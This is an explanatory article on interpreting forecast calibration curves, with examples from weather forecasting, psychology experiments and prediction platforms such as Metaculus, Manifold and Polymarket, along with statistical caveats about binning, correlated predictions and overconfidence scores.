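Overforecasting puts the whole curve below the diagonal, and underforecasting puts it above. UNBC's *How to interpret a reliability table* describes the same pattern horizontally, with points to the right of the diagonal indicating overforecasting and points to the left indicating underforecasting.

Williams reported an early case in 1951, from an experiment in Salt Lake City in the winter of 1949–50. Eight professional forecasters gave each 12-hour precipitation forecast a probability of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. Over 1,095 forecasts, their probabilities were too high through most of the range. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that this was a natural form of hedging, since people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about being caught in the rain without one. They also report the same bias in 7,188 later forecasts from Seattle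 and Great Falls, Montana.

The umbrella explanation is a guess, though laboratory results give it some support. When people judged general-knowledge statements, where neither kind of mistake is worse than the other, their errors were roughly symmetrical. But not all rain forecasters overpredict rain, and those in Philadelphia slightly underpredicted it. A simple check for either bias is to compare the average forecast with the base rate. In Philadelphia these were 16% and 18%, so the forecasts implied about 25 fewer wet periods than occurred, a difference of roughly two standard deviations if the forecasts were independent.

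### Too extreme or too timid

When a forecaster is overconfident, the low probabilities are too low and the high ones too high, so the curve is flatter than the diagonal and crosses it. Root found this pattern in 4,138 precipitation forecasts and published the result in 1962. Stallard notes that Root still concluded from four winters of forecasts in San Francisco that experienced forecasters could give economically useful probabilities up to two days ahead.

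The Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* gives an example from seasonal forecasting. The event is a temperature in the warmest fifth of the historical record, so its long-run frequency is 20%. When the forecast probability is 65%, the event happens about 55% of the time. A user can roughly correct for this by reading 65% as 55%.

A straight line is a useful simplification here. If the average forecast equals the base rate $\bar d$, a simple curve has the form

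$$\text{observed frequency} = \bar d + s\,(f - \bar d)$$

where $f$ is the forecast probability and $s$ is the slope. A slope of 1 is the diagonal, a slope below 1 means overconfidence and a slope above 1 means underconfidence. The line crosses the diagonal at the base rate, which need not be anywhere near 50%. For an event that happens 10% of the time, an overconfident curve lies below the diagonal everywhere from 10% to 100%, and a hasty reader could easily mistake it for overforecasting. The lowest bins and the average forecast tell the two apart.

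Underconfidence makes the curve steeper than the diagonal. Events given low probabilities happen less often than forecast, and events given high probabilities happen more often. Meteorologists often describe seasonal forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pattern of air pressure that influences European winters, as underconfident. Using a linear statistical model, Strommen, MacRae and Christensen show that a known puzzle in these forecasts is equivalent to a reliability diagram with a slope above 1.

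The same people can be overconfident on one set of questions and underconfident on another. In a 1962 study by Oskamp, people used personality-test profiles to judge whether hospital patients were there for psychiatric or medical reasons, and gave the probability that each judgment was right. Undergraduates were right 70% of the time in their first session, with an average confidence of 78%. On the easy profiles, all the judges together were right 87% of the time, with an average confidence of 83%.

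Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found a similar effect in 16 experiments or parts of experiments. The share of correct answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People became more confident as the questions got easier, but their confidence rose less than their accuracy. A curve may therefore reflect the difficulty of the questions as much as the person answering them.

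When the forecasts contain no information, the curve is flat. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff came close to this with two nearly impossible tasks. In one, people judged whether children in Europe or Asia had drawn some small sketches, and 53% of the answers were correct. In the other, they studied stock charts and predicted whether each price would be higher or lower three weeks later, and 47% were correct. High-confidence answers were no more reliable than the rest. In a similar task with handwriting, people who had first studied ten samples labelled as European or American got 71% right. Those who had studied the same samples without labels got 51% right and were much worse calibrated.

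The Philadelphia curve faintly resembles Root's. It lies above the diagonal up to 50%, and three of its four points from 60% upwards lie below it. But all four are inside their consistency bars, so the forecasts give no good evidence of overconfidence at the upper end.

### The same forecasts on a 50–100% scale

Psychologists often use only half of the horizontal axis. In what Lichtenstein and colleagues call the half-range method, people choose whichever of two answers they think is more likely, then give a probability from 50% to 100% that it is correct. In the full-range method, they give a probability from 0% to 100% that a statement is true.

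Curves have different shapes on the half-range scale. Suppose an overconfident forecaster says 20% and 80% equally often, and rain follows 30% of the first group and 70% of the second. On the full-range scale, the first point is above the diagonal and the second is below it. On the half-range scale, a 20% chance of rain becomes an 80% chance of a dry day, and that forecast is correct 70% of the time. Both groups are now plotted at the same point, with a forecast of 80% and a frequency of 70%. The curve lies below the diagonal instead of crossing it.

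The table applies the same conversion to other forecasters who say 20% and 80% equally often.

| Type of forecaster | Event happens after a 20% forecast | Event happens after an 80% forecast | Share correct at 80% on the half-range scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Underconfident | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Overforecasting | 10% | 70% | 80% |
| Underforecasting | 30% | 90% | 80% |
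| No information (flat curve) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The overforecaster and the underforecaster both look perfectly calibrated on the half-range scale, because their errors about rain and about dry weather cancel. A half-range diagram can therefore show overconfidence but can hide a consistent bias towards "yes" or "no". The meaning of a curve below the diagonal depends on where the horizontal axis begins.

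### What the curve leaves out

A forecaster in Philadelphia who said 18% every time would have produced a single point at (18%, 18%), exactly on the diagonal. Stallard observed that forecasts near the long-run average would agree very well with the observed frequencies but serve very little purpose, because nobody could tell from them when to expect rain.

The Brier score shows the difference between the constant 18% forecast, which would have scored 0.147, and the real forecasts, which scored about 0.113. In Murphy's decomposition, the real forecasts' score is the uncertainty (0.147) minus the resolution (0.035) plus the miscalibration (0.0014), so better calibration could barely improve it. Even 0.0014 may overstate the miscalibration, since perfectly calibrated forecasts in the same ten groups would show about 0.0011 on average by chance.

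So a visible gap on the diagram may worsen the score only slightly. The UNBC guide describes a "no skill line", on which a forecast's miscalibration cancels its resolution. The line runs halfway between the diagonal and a horizontal line at the base rate. For a forecast of 60% in Philadelphia, it lies at 39%. The observed frequency of 50% is well above that, so these forecasts were still useful despite being ten points too high. They scored 0.26, while a constant forecast of 18% would have scored 0.35 on the same occasions.

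Dickey argues that past results can help to correct calibration but not resolution, and Zhu and Ebert say the same of statistical corrections. Such corrections need enough data. Jarman tried to recalibrate the US National Hurricane Center's 48-hour forecasts during the 2013 season and found no improvement, and corrections carried over from one year to another could make the forecasts worse.

Lichtenstein and colleagues warned that people rewarded only for calibration during training might learn to give the base rate every time. They suggested also showing trainees the resolution part of their score.

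Unlike the curve, a histogram of the forecasts shows how sharp they were, meaning how close they were to 0% or 100%. In Philadelphia, 47% of the forecasts were below 10% and 9% were 60% or higher, so many of them were sharp. The Met Office notes that a histogram that peaks near the long-run frequency indicates forecasts that add little to the historical record.

Anyone can make sharp forecasts by saying 0% or 100% at random. Buschow and Bröcker (2023), in *Theory and tools of statistical forecast verification*, caution that sharpness is desirable only if the forecasts are reliable. When they are, every observed frequency equals its forecast, so the histogram's spread around the base rate also shows the forecasts' resolution. If two forecasters both have points on the diagonal for the same events, the one with the wider histogram knows more about which events will happen.

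The histogram also shows which parts of the curve matter. In a 1974 study by Sieber, 20 students gave probabilities for the four possible answers to each question in a classroom exam. For 77% of the questions, they gave one answer 100% and the others 0%, and the chosen answer was correct 98.7% of the time. The middle of their calibration curve was irregular, but it represented only the other 23% of questions, on which they expressed some doubt.

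## Calibration plots on forecasting platforms

Each 12-hour period in the Philadelphia table has one forecast and one outcome. On a forecasting platform, hundreds of people may give probabilities for the same question and revise them for months, so whoever draws the plot has to decide what counts as a forecast. Platforms decide this differently, and the choice can change the shape of the curve.

### What the platforms plot

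Metaculus asks its users for probabilities and combines them into a "Community Prediction", which its FAQ describes as the median of the users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. Users can revise their forecasts until a question closes. Metaculus then resolves the question by recording the outcome, but it doesn't score questions whose outcome stays unclear or whose wording proves faulty. The FAQ doesn't explain how Metaculus bins the calibration plot or what any bars on it mean.

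Readers can filter the track record by date and subject, an option that Metaculus' *Track record improvements* (2018) introduced for both the whole site and individual users. By 2023 they could also choose when to evaluate the forecasts. For questions resolved by mid-March of that year, the community's Brier score was about 0.09 at resolution, the default setting, but about 0.13 over the whole time the questions were open. Forecasts usually improve as the answer becomes clear, so the default gave a more favorable score. The calibration plot also looks good. According to a comment on *Simple Forecasting Metrics?*, events that the community put at 80% happened about 82% of the time.

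On Manifold, people bet play money on questions, and the market price serves as the probability. According to Manifold's *Calibration*, the site samples 2% of all past trades every hour, drawing from resolved yes-or-no questions with at least 15 traders. In March 2026 the sample held about 91,000 trades. The site plots each trade at the average of the probabilities before and after it, and groups trades with similar probabilities. The page doesn't describe any bars on the plot.

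Counting trades gives the most heavily traded questions the most weight. It also includes prices that lasted only briefly. A trade that pushes a price from 40% to 80% enters the plot at 60%, even if another trader reverses it a minute later. Manifold notes that the market may be more accurate than it appears in the plot.

A plot of one trader's bets should be read differently, because a good trader's "yes" bets should lie above the diagonal. Someone who buys "yes" at 80% thinks the event is more likely than that, and would only break even if exactly 80% of such bets paid out. A user who raised this point in Manifold's *Why does Metaculus calculate their overconfidence score like this?* wanted a trader's 80% purchases to look underconfident, to leave room for profit.

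Polymarket and Kalshi are real-money markets. *How accurate is Polymarket?*, a copy of the company's accuracy page, uses prices from five fixed times between one month and four hours before resolution, and gives an accuracy figure for each, such as 95.4% at four hours and 88.2% at one day. Accuracy is different from calibration. If every market were perfectly calibrated at 60%, the favourite would win only 60% of the time.

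Independent analysts have also plotted these markets. *Evaluating the Wisdom of the Crowd* covers Kalshi's weather markets and lets the reader choose the time of the price and the number of bins, from 5 to 100. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* examined 7,661 resolved markets in 2026 and found that prices were well calibrated near 0% and 100% but too low in the middle. The accompanying plot, *Are prediction markets accurate?*, uses larger dots for fuller bins and fades the dots for bins with fewer than 50 markets, including most of those in the middle range. For 50 independent markets priced near 50%, a 90% consistency bar extends about 12 percentage points on either side of the diagonal, so the evidence for underpricing is much weaker than one would expect from a total of 7,661 markets.

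### When to read the price

Some plots use the average probability over a question's lifetime, which need not be calibrated even if every forecast was. Suppose a market on a coin toss stands at 50% before the toss and moves to 100% or 0% once people see the coin. If the two periods are equally long, the average is 75% for every toss that lands heads and 25% for every toss that lands tails. A plot of these averages would show "75%" events always happening and "25%" events never happening, so the market would look badly underconfident even though its price was calibrated at every moment.

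This happens with real data too. In one comparison of platforms, Manifold looked almost perfectly calibrated when the plot used the price at the midpoint of each market instead of the lifetime average. Kalshi then looked, if anything, slightly overconfident, while Metaculus still looked underconfident.

Using a fixed time avoids the averaging problem, but the result still depends on which time the analyst picks. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* (2026) compared prices at three stages of a market. Three days after a market opened, prices were about eight percentage points too high on average. At the midpoint the gap was about six points, and three days before resolution it was one point.

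Those figures may exaggerate the bias, because the analysis left out markets that lasted less than a week or had fewer than three traders. Nobody could have applied these filters when the forecasts were made. A question such as "Will the minister resign by December?" can resolve "yes" at any time, but usually resolves "no" only at the deadline. Leaving out short-lived markets removes some quick "yes" outcomes, which makes the remaining prices look too high. The author decided to withdraw the post after a reader pointed out the problem. The author had also noted that 6,082 of the markets were about New Year's resolutions for 2024, that only 16% of these markets resolved "yes", and that they probably accounted for much of the bias.

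A calibration record based on prices taken four hours before resolution can be similarly hard to apply to a live market. Readers know roughly when an election market will resolve, but they don't know when someone will resign, so they can't tell whether the four-hour record applies to the current price of a resignation market.

### Many predictions, few outcomes

In October 2016 Metaculus published a calibration plot in a post called *Analysis of 20,000 predictions*. The 20,000 were all the predictions users had made on the site, on about 300 questions, but the plot covered only those by the better predictors on the first 48 questions to resolve. It showed good calibration at low probabilities, but events given high probabilities happened less often than predicted. Metaculus suggested that people overlook some of the many ways a likely event can fail to happen.

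That explanation may be right, but 48 questions are too few to test it well. Suppose that 12 of them each received 100 predictions of 80%. If the 1,200 predictions had separate outcomes, the observed frequency would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. With only 12 outcomes, the standard deviation is about 11.5 points. If one question had turned out differently, the outcomes of 100 predictions would have changed together, and the observed frequency would have moved by more than eight percentage points.

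More predictions on the same 12 questions would not help. They would show more precisely what people believed, but reveal nothing new about how often such events happen. The problem is worse when some questions are much more popular than others. If question $k$ contributes $m_k$ predictions to a bin, and the questions' outcomes are independent, the bin is worth about as much as

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k m_k\right)^2}{\sum_k m_k^2}$$

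equally weighted questions. With 1,000 predictions on one question and 100 on each of nine others, $K_{\text{eff}}$ is 3.3. The bin contains 1,900 predictions on ten questions, but is about as informative as three. Manifold's sample of trades has the same weakness, since a popular question can contribute a great many of them.

Revisions also make the bins depend on one another. If the forecast for a question climbs from 30% to 90% and the question then resolves "no", the observed frequency falls in every bin the forecast passed through. One unexpected outcome may therefore put several neighbouring points below the diagonal. A data set can contain many forecasts for the same question. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* mentions up to 101 community predictions for each Metaculus question.

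In an early analysis of Metaculus, a user answering *Is there any information on how well-calibrated the community predictions are* plotted calibration using the final median forecast on each of 71 resolved questions. The user simulated 80,000 sets of outcomes to draw bands around the diagonal, which work like consistency bars. Events with medians between 14% and 45% happened only about 11% of the time, and part of the curve lay outside the bands, which is some evidence that those medians were too high.

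The second plot used 3,723 individual predictions on the same 71 questions. The user drew no bands on it, calling the predictions "a correlated mess that I can't deal with". Events that individuals gave a 1% chance happened about 40% of the time, and events they gave a 99% chance happened about 80% of the time. Errors as large as the one at 1% are hard to dismiss, but the number of predictions does not show how many different questions produced those errors.

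### Metaculus on artificial intelligence

In 2023 Metaculus staff members Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred analysed the site's record on questions about artificial intelligence. They were responding to a claim that the community did little better than chance, based on a Brier score of 0.237 for a smaller set of questions. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The staff included all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions, which had attracted 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users, and found a score of 0.207.

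A forecaster who knows the true chance $p$ of each event still has an expected Brier score of $p(1-p)$, which is worse than 0.207 whenever $p$ is between about 29% and 71%. A score of 0.207 therefore doesn't show poor calibration.

To check calibration, the staff plotted the Community Prediction with a 50% confidence interval around each point. About half of the intervals reached the diagonal, which is what calibrated forecasts would produce, because a 50% interval should miss the true frequency about half the time. The same share of misses would suggest poor calibration if these were 90% intervals.

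Badly calibrated forecasts could also have produced this result. If the 64 questions were spread evenly over ten bins, each bin would hold about six, and a 50% interval in the middle of the scale would extend roughly 14 percentage points above and below the plotted point. Many intervals would then reach the diagonal even if the forecasts were off by ten percentage points.

The staff also ran a simulation in which each question resolved "yes" with a probability equal to its average Community Prediction. These perfectly calibrated forecasts scored worse than the actual 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so that score would not be unusual for a calibrated community. The staff concluded that they had too little information to say whether the Community Prediction was well calibrated. Having 10,497 forecasts did not solve this problem, because they covered only 64 outcomes.

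In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) looked for systematic optimism or pessimism in a set of AI forecasts commissioned in 2019. Only 69 of the set's 111 questions had resolved by June 2023.

### One record and three tests of overconfidence

Metaculus has also offered users an overconfidence score, which reduces the whole curve to one number. A reply to the Manifold user's question explains the idea. Take every forecast $f$ and move it towards 50% by the same proportion $a$:

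$$f_{\text{adjusted}} = f - a\,(f - 0.5)$$

The overconfidence score is the value of $a$ that would have given the best Brier score on the user's past forecasts. Setting the derivative of the Brier score to zero gives

$$a = \frac{\sum_i (f_i - d_i)(f_i - 0.5)}{\sum_i (f_i - 0.5)^2}$$

where $d_i$ is the outcome, as before. If a forecaster says 90% ten times and is right eight times, $a$ is 0.25, and the adjustment turns 90% into 80%. A score of zero means that no such adjustment would have helped. A positive score indicates overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. At a score of 1, the forecaster would have done best to say 50% every time.

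The adjustment always moves forecasts towards 50%, even when the base rate is far from it. The Philadelphia rain forecasts score about 0.06, which suggests slight overconfidence, but about nine-tenths of the numerator comes from forecasts below 50%, which were a little too low. Because rain was uncommon, mild underforecasting counts as overconfidence in this formula.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, has reported this score alongside other tests. Its staff predict the results of their grants, for example that a grantee has a 70% chance of reaching a milestone within a year. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) covers 2,850 of these predictions, of which 743 had been scored as true or false. Each point on the calibration plot has what Open Philanthropy calls a 90% credible interval, which readers can use like a confidence interval.

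The post described the predictions as reasonably well calibrated overall, with an exception at the top of the scale. A reader disagreed. Five bins, two at the lower end and three at the upper end, all leaned towards overconfidence, and the reader argued that several weak signs in the same direction add up to decent evidence. A reply from Open Philanthropy's side tried three ways of combining them:

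| Test | Result | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all forecasts into two bins, below and above 50% | Both points lean towards overconfidence, but their 90% intervals overlap the diagonal | Weak |
| Compute the overconfidence score | 0.175 | Unclear, because the score came without an interval |
| Fit a straight line to the ten points of the curve | 95% confidence interval for the slope: 0.77 to 1.00 (0.996 before rounding) | Stronger, but only just excludes a slope of 1 |

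Pooling is a weak test because the small errors of cautious forecasts dilute the larger errors of bold ones. If the right adjustment is 0.175, a forecast of 95% is about eight percentage points too high, but a forecast of 60% is less than two points too high. A fitted line uses the fact that the error grows towards the ends of the scale.

An ordinary line fit to ten points gives a nearly empty bin as much influence as a full one. The reader suggested fitting the line to all 743 individual predictions instead, which would solve this. The reader also warned that the errors might not be symmetrical. For example, if staff tend to ask whether something good will happen, optimism could make their probabilities too high throughout. All three tests use the same outcomes, so they aren't independent evidence. Together they make mild overconfidence likely but don't establish its size.

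### Folded plots and the 50% dispute

Some plots fold the scale by replacing each forecast below 50% with its complement, which gives the half-range scale psychologists use, from 50% to 100%. Folding puts more forecasts in each bin. It also removes the effect of wording, since "20% that the bill passes" and "80% that the bill fails" both become 80% forecasts.

But folding hides any difference in calibration between low and high probabilities. Metaculus's 2016 plot, for example, showed good calibration at low probabilities and overprediction at high ones. Suppose 10 of 100 events forecast at 10% happen, and 80 of 100 forecast at 90%. Folding combines these into 200 forecasts at 90%, of which 170, or 85%, are right. The plot would suggest slight overconfidence at both ends, even though the 10% forecasts were perfectly calibrated. The overconfidence score also hides this difference, because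 swapping "yes" and "no" doesn't change its value.

People disagree about how to treat forecasts of exactly 50% on a folded plot. These forecasts favour neither side, so the share that comes out "right" depends only on how the forecaster worded the question. One proposal is to leave them out, or to count exactly half of them as right. Critics object that this creates a jump, because a forecast of 50.001% would count in the normal way. Defenders answer that every folded plot already has a jump at 50%, since the favoured side switches from "no" to "yes" there. A compromise is to give forecasts less weight the closer they are to 50%.

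The choice matters little, because forecasts near 50% provide very little evidence about overconfidence. Distinguishing a success rate of 51% from one of 50% takes about 10,000 independent forecasts, even with a threshold of only two standard deviations. On an unfolded plot, however, the 50% forecasts are useful. If only 35% of them resolve "yes", the forecaster is probably overestimating the chance of "yes" in that part of the scale.

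### A checklist for reading a platform's plot

1. Find out whether one forecast means a person's prediction, a trade or a price, and when it was recorded.
2. Count the resolved questions in each bin, and ignore the number of predictions or trades.
3. Check which questions are missing, and whether anyone could have known to exclude them when the forecasts were made.
4. See whether the bars surround the points or the diagonal, and whether they are 50%, 90% or 95% bars.
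5. Look at where the horizontal axis starts. If it starts at 50%, the plot is folded.
6. If the site allows it, change the date of the forecasts and the number of bins, and trust only the features that remain.
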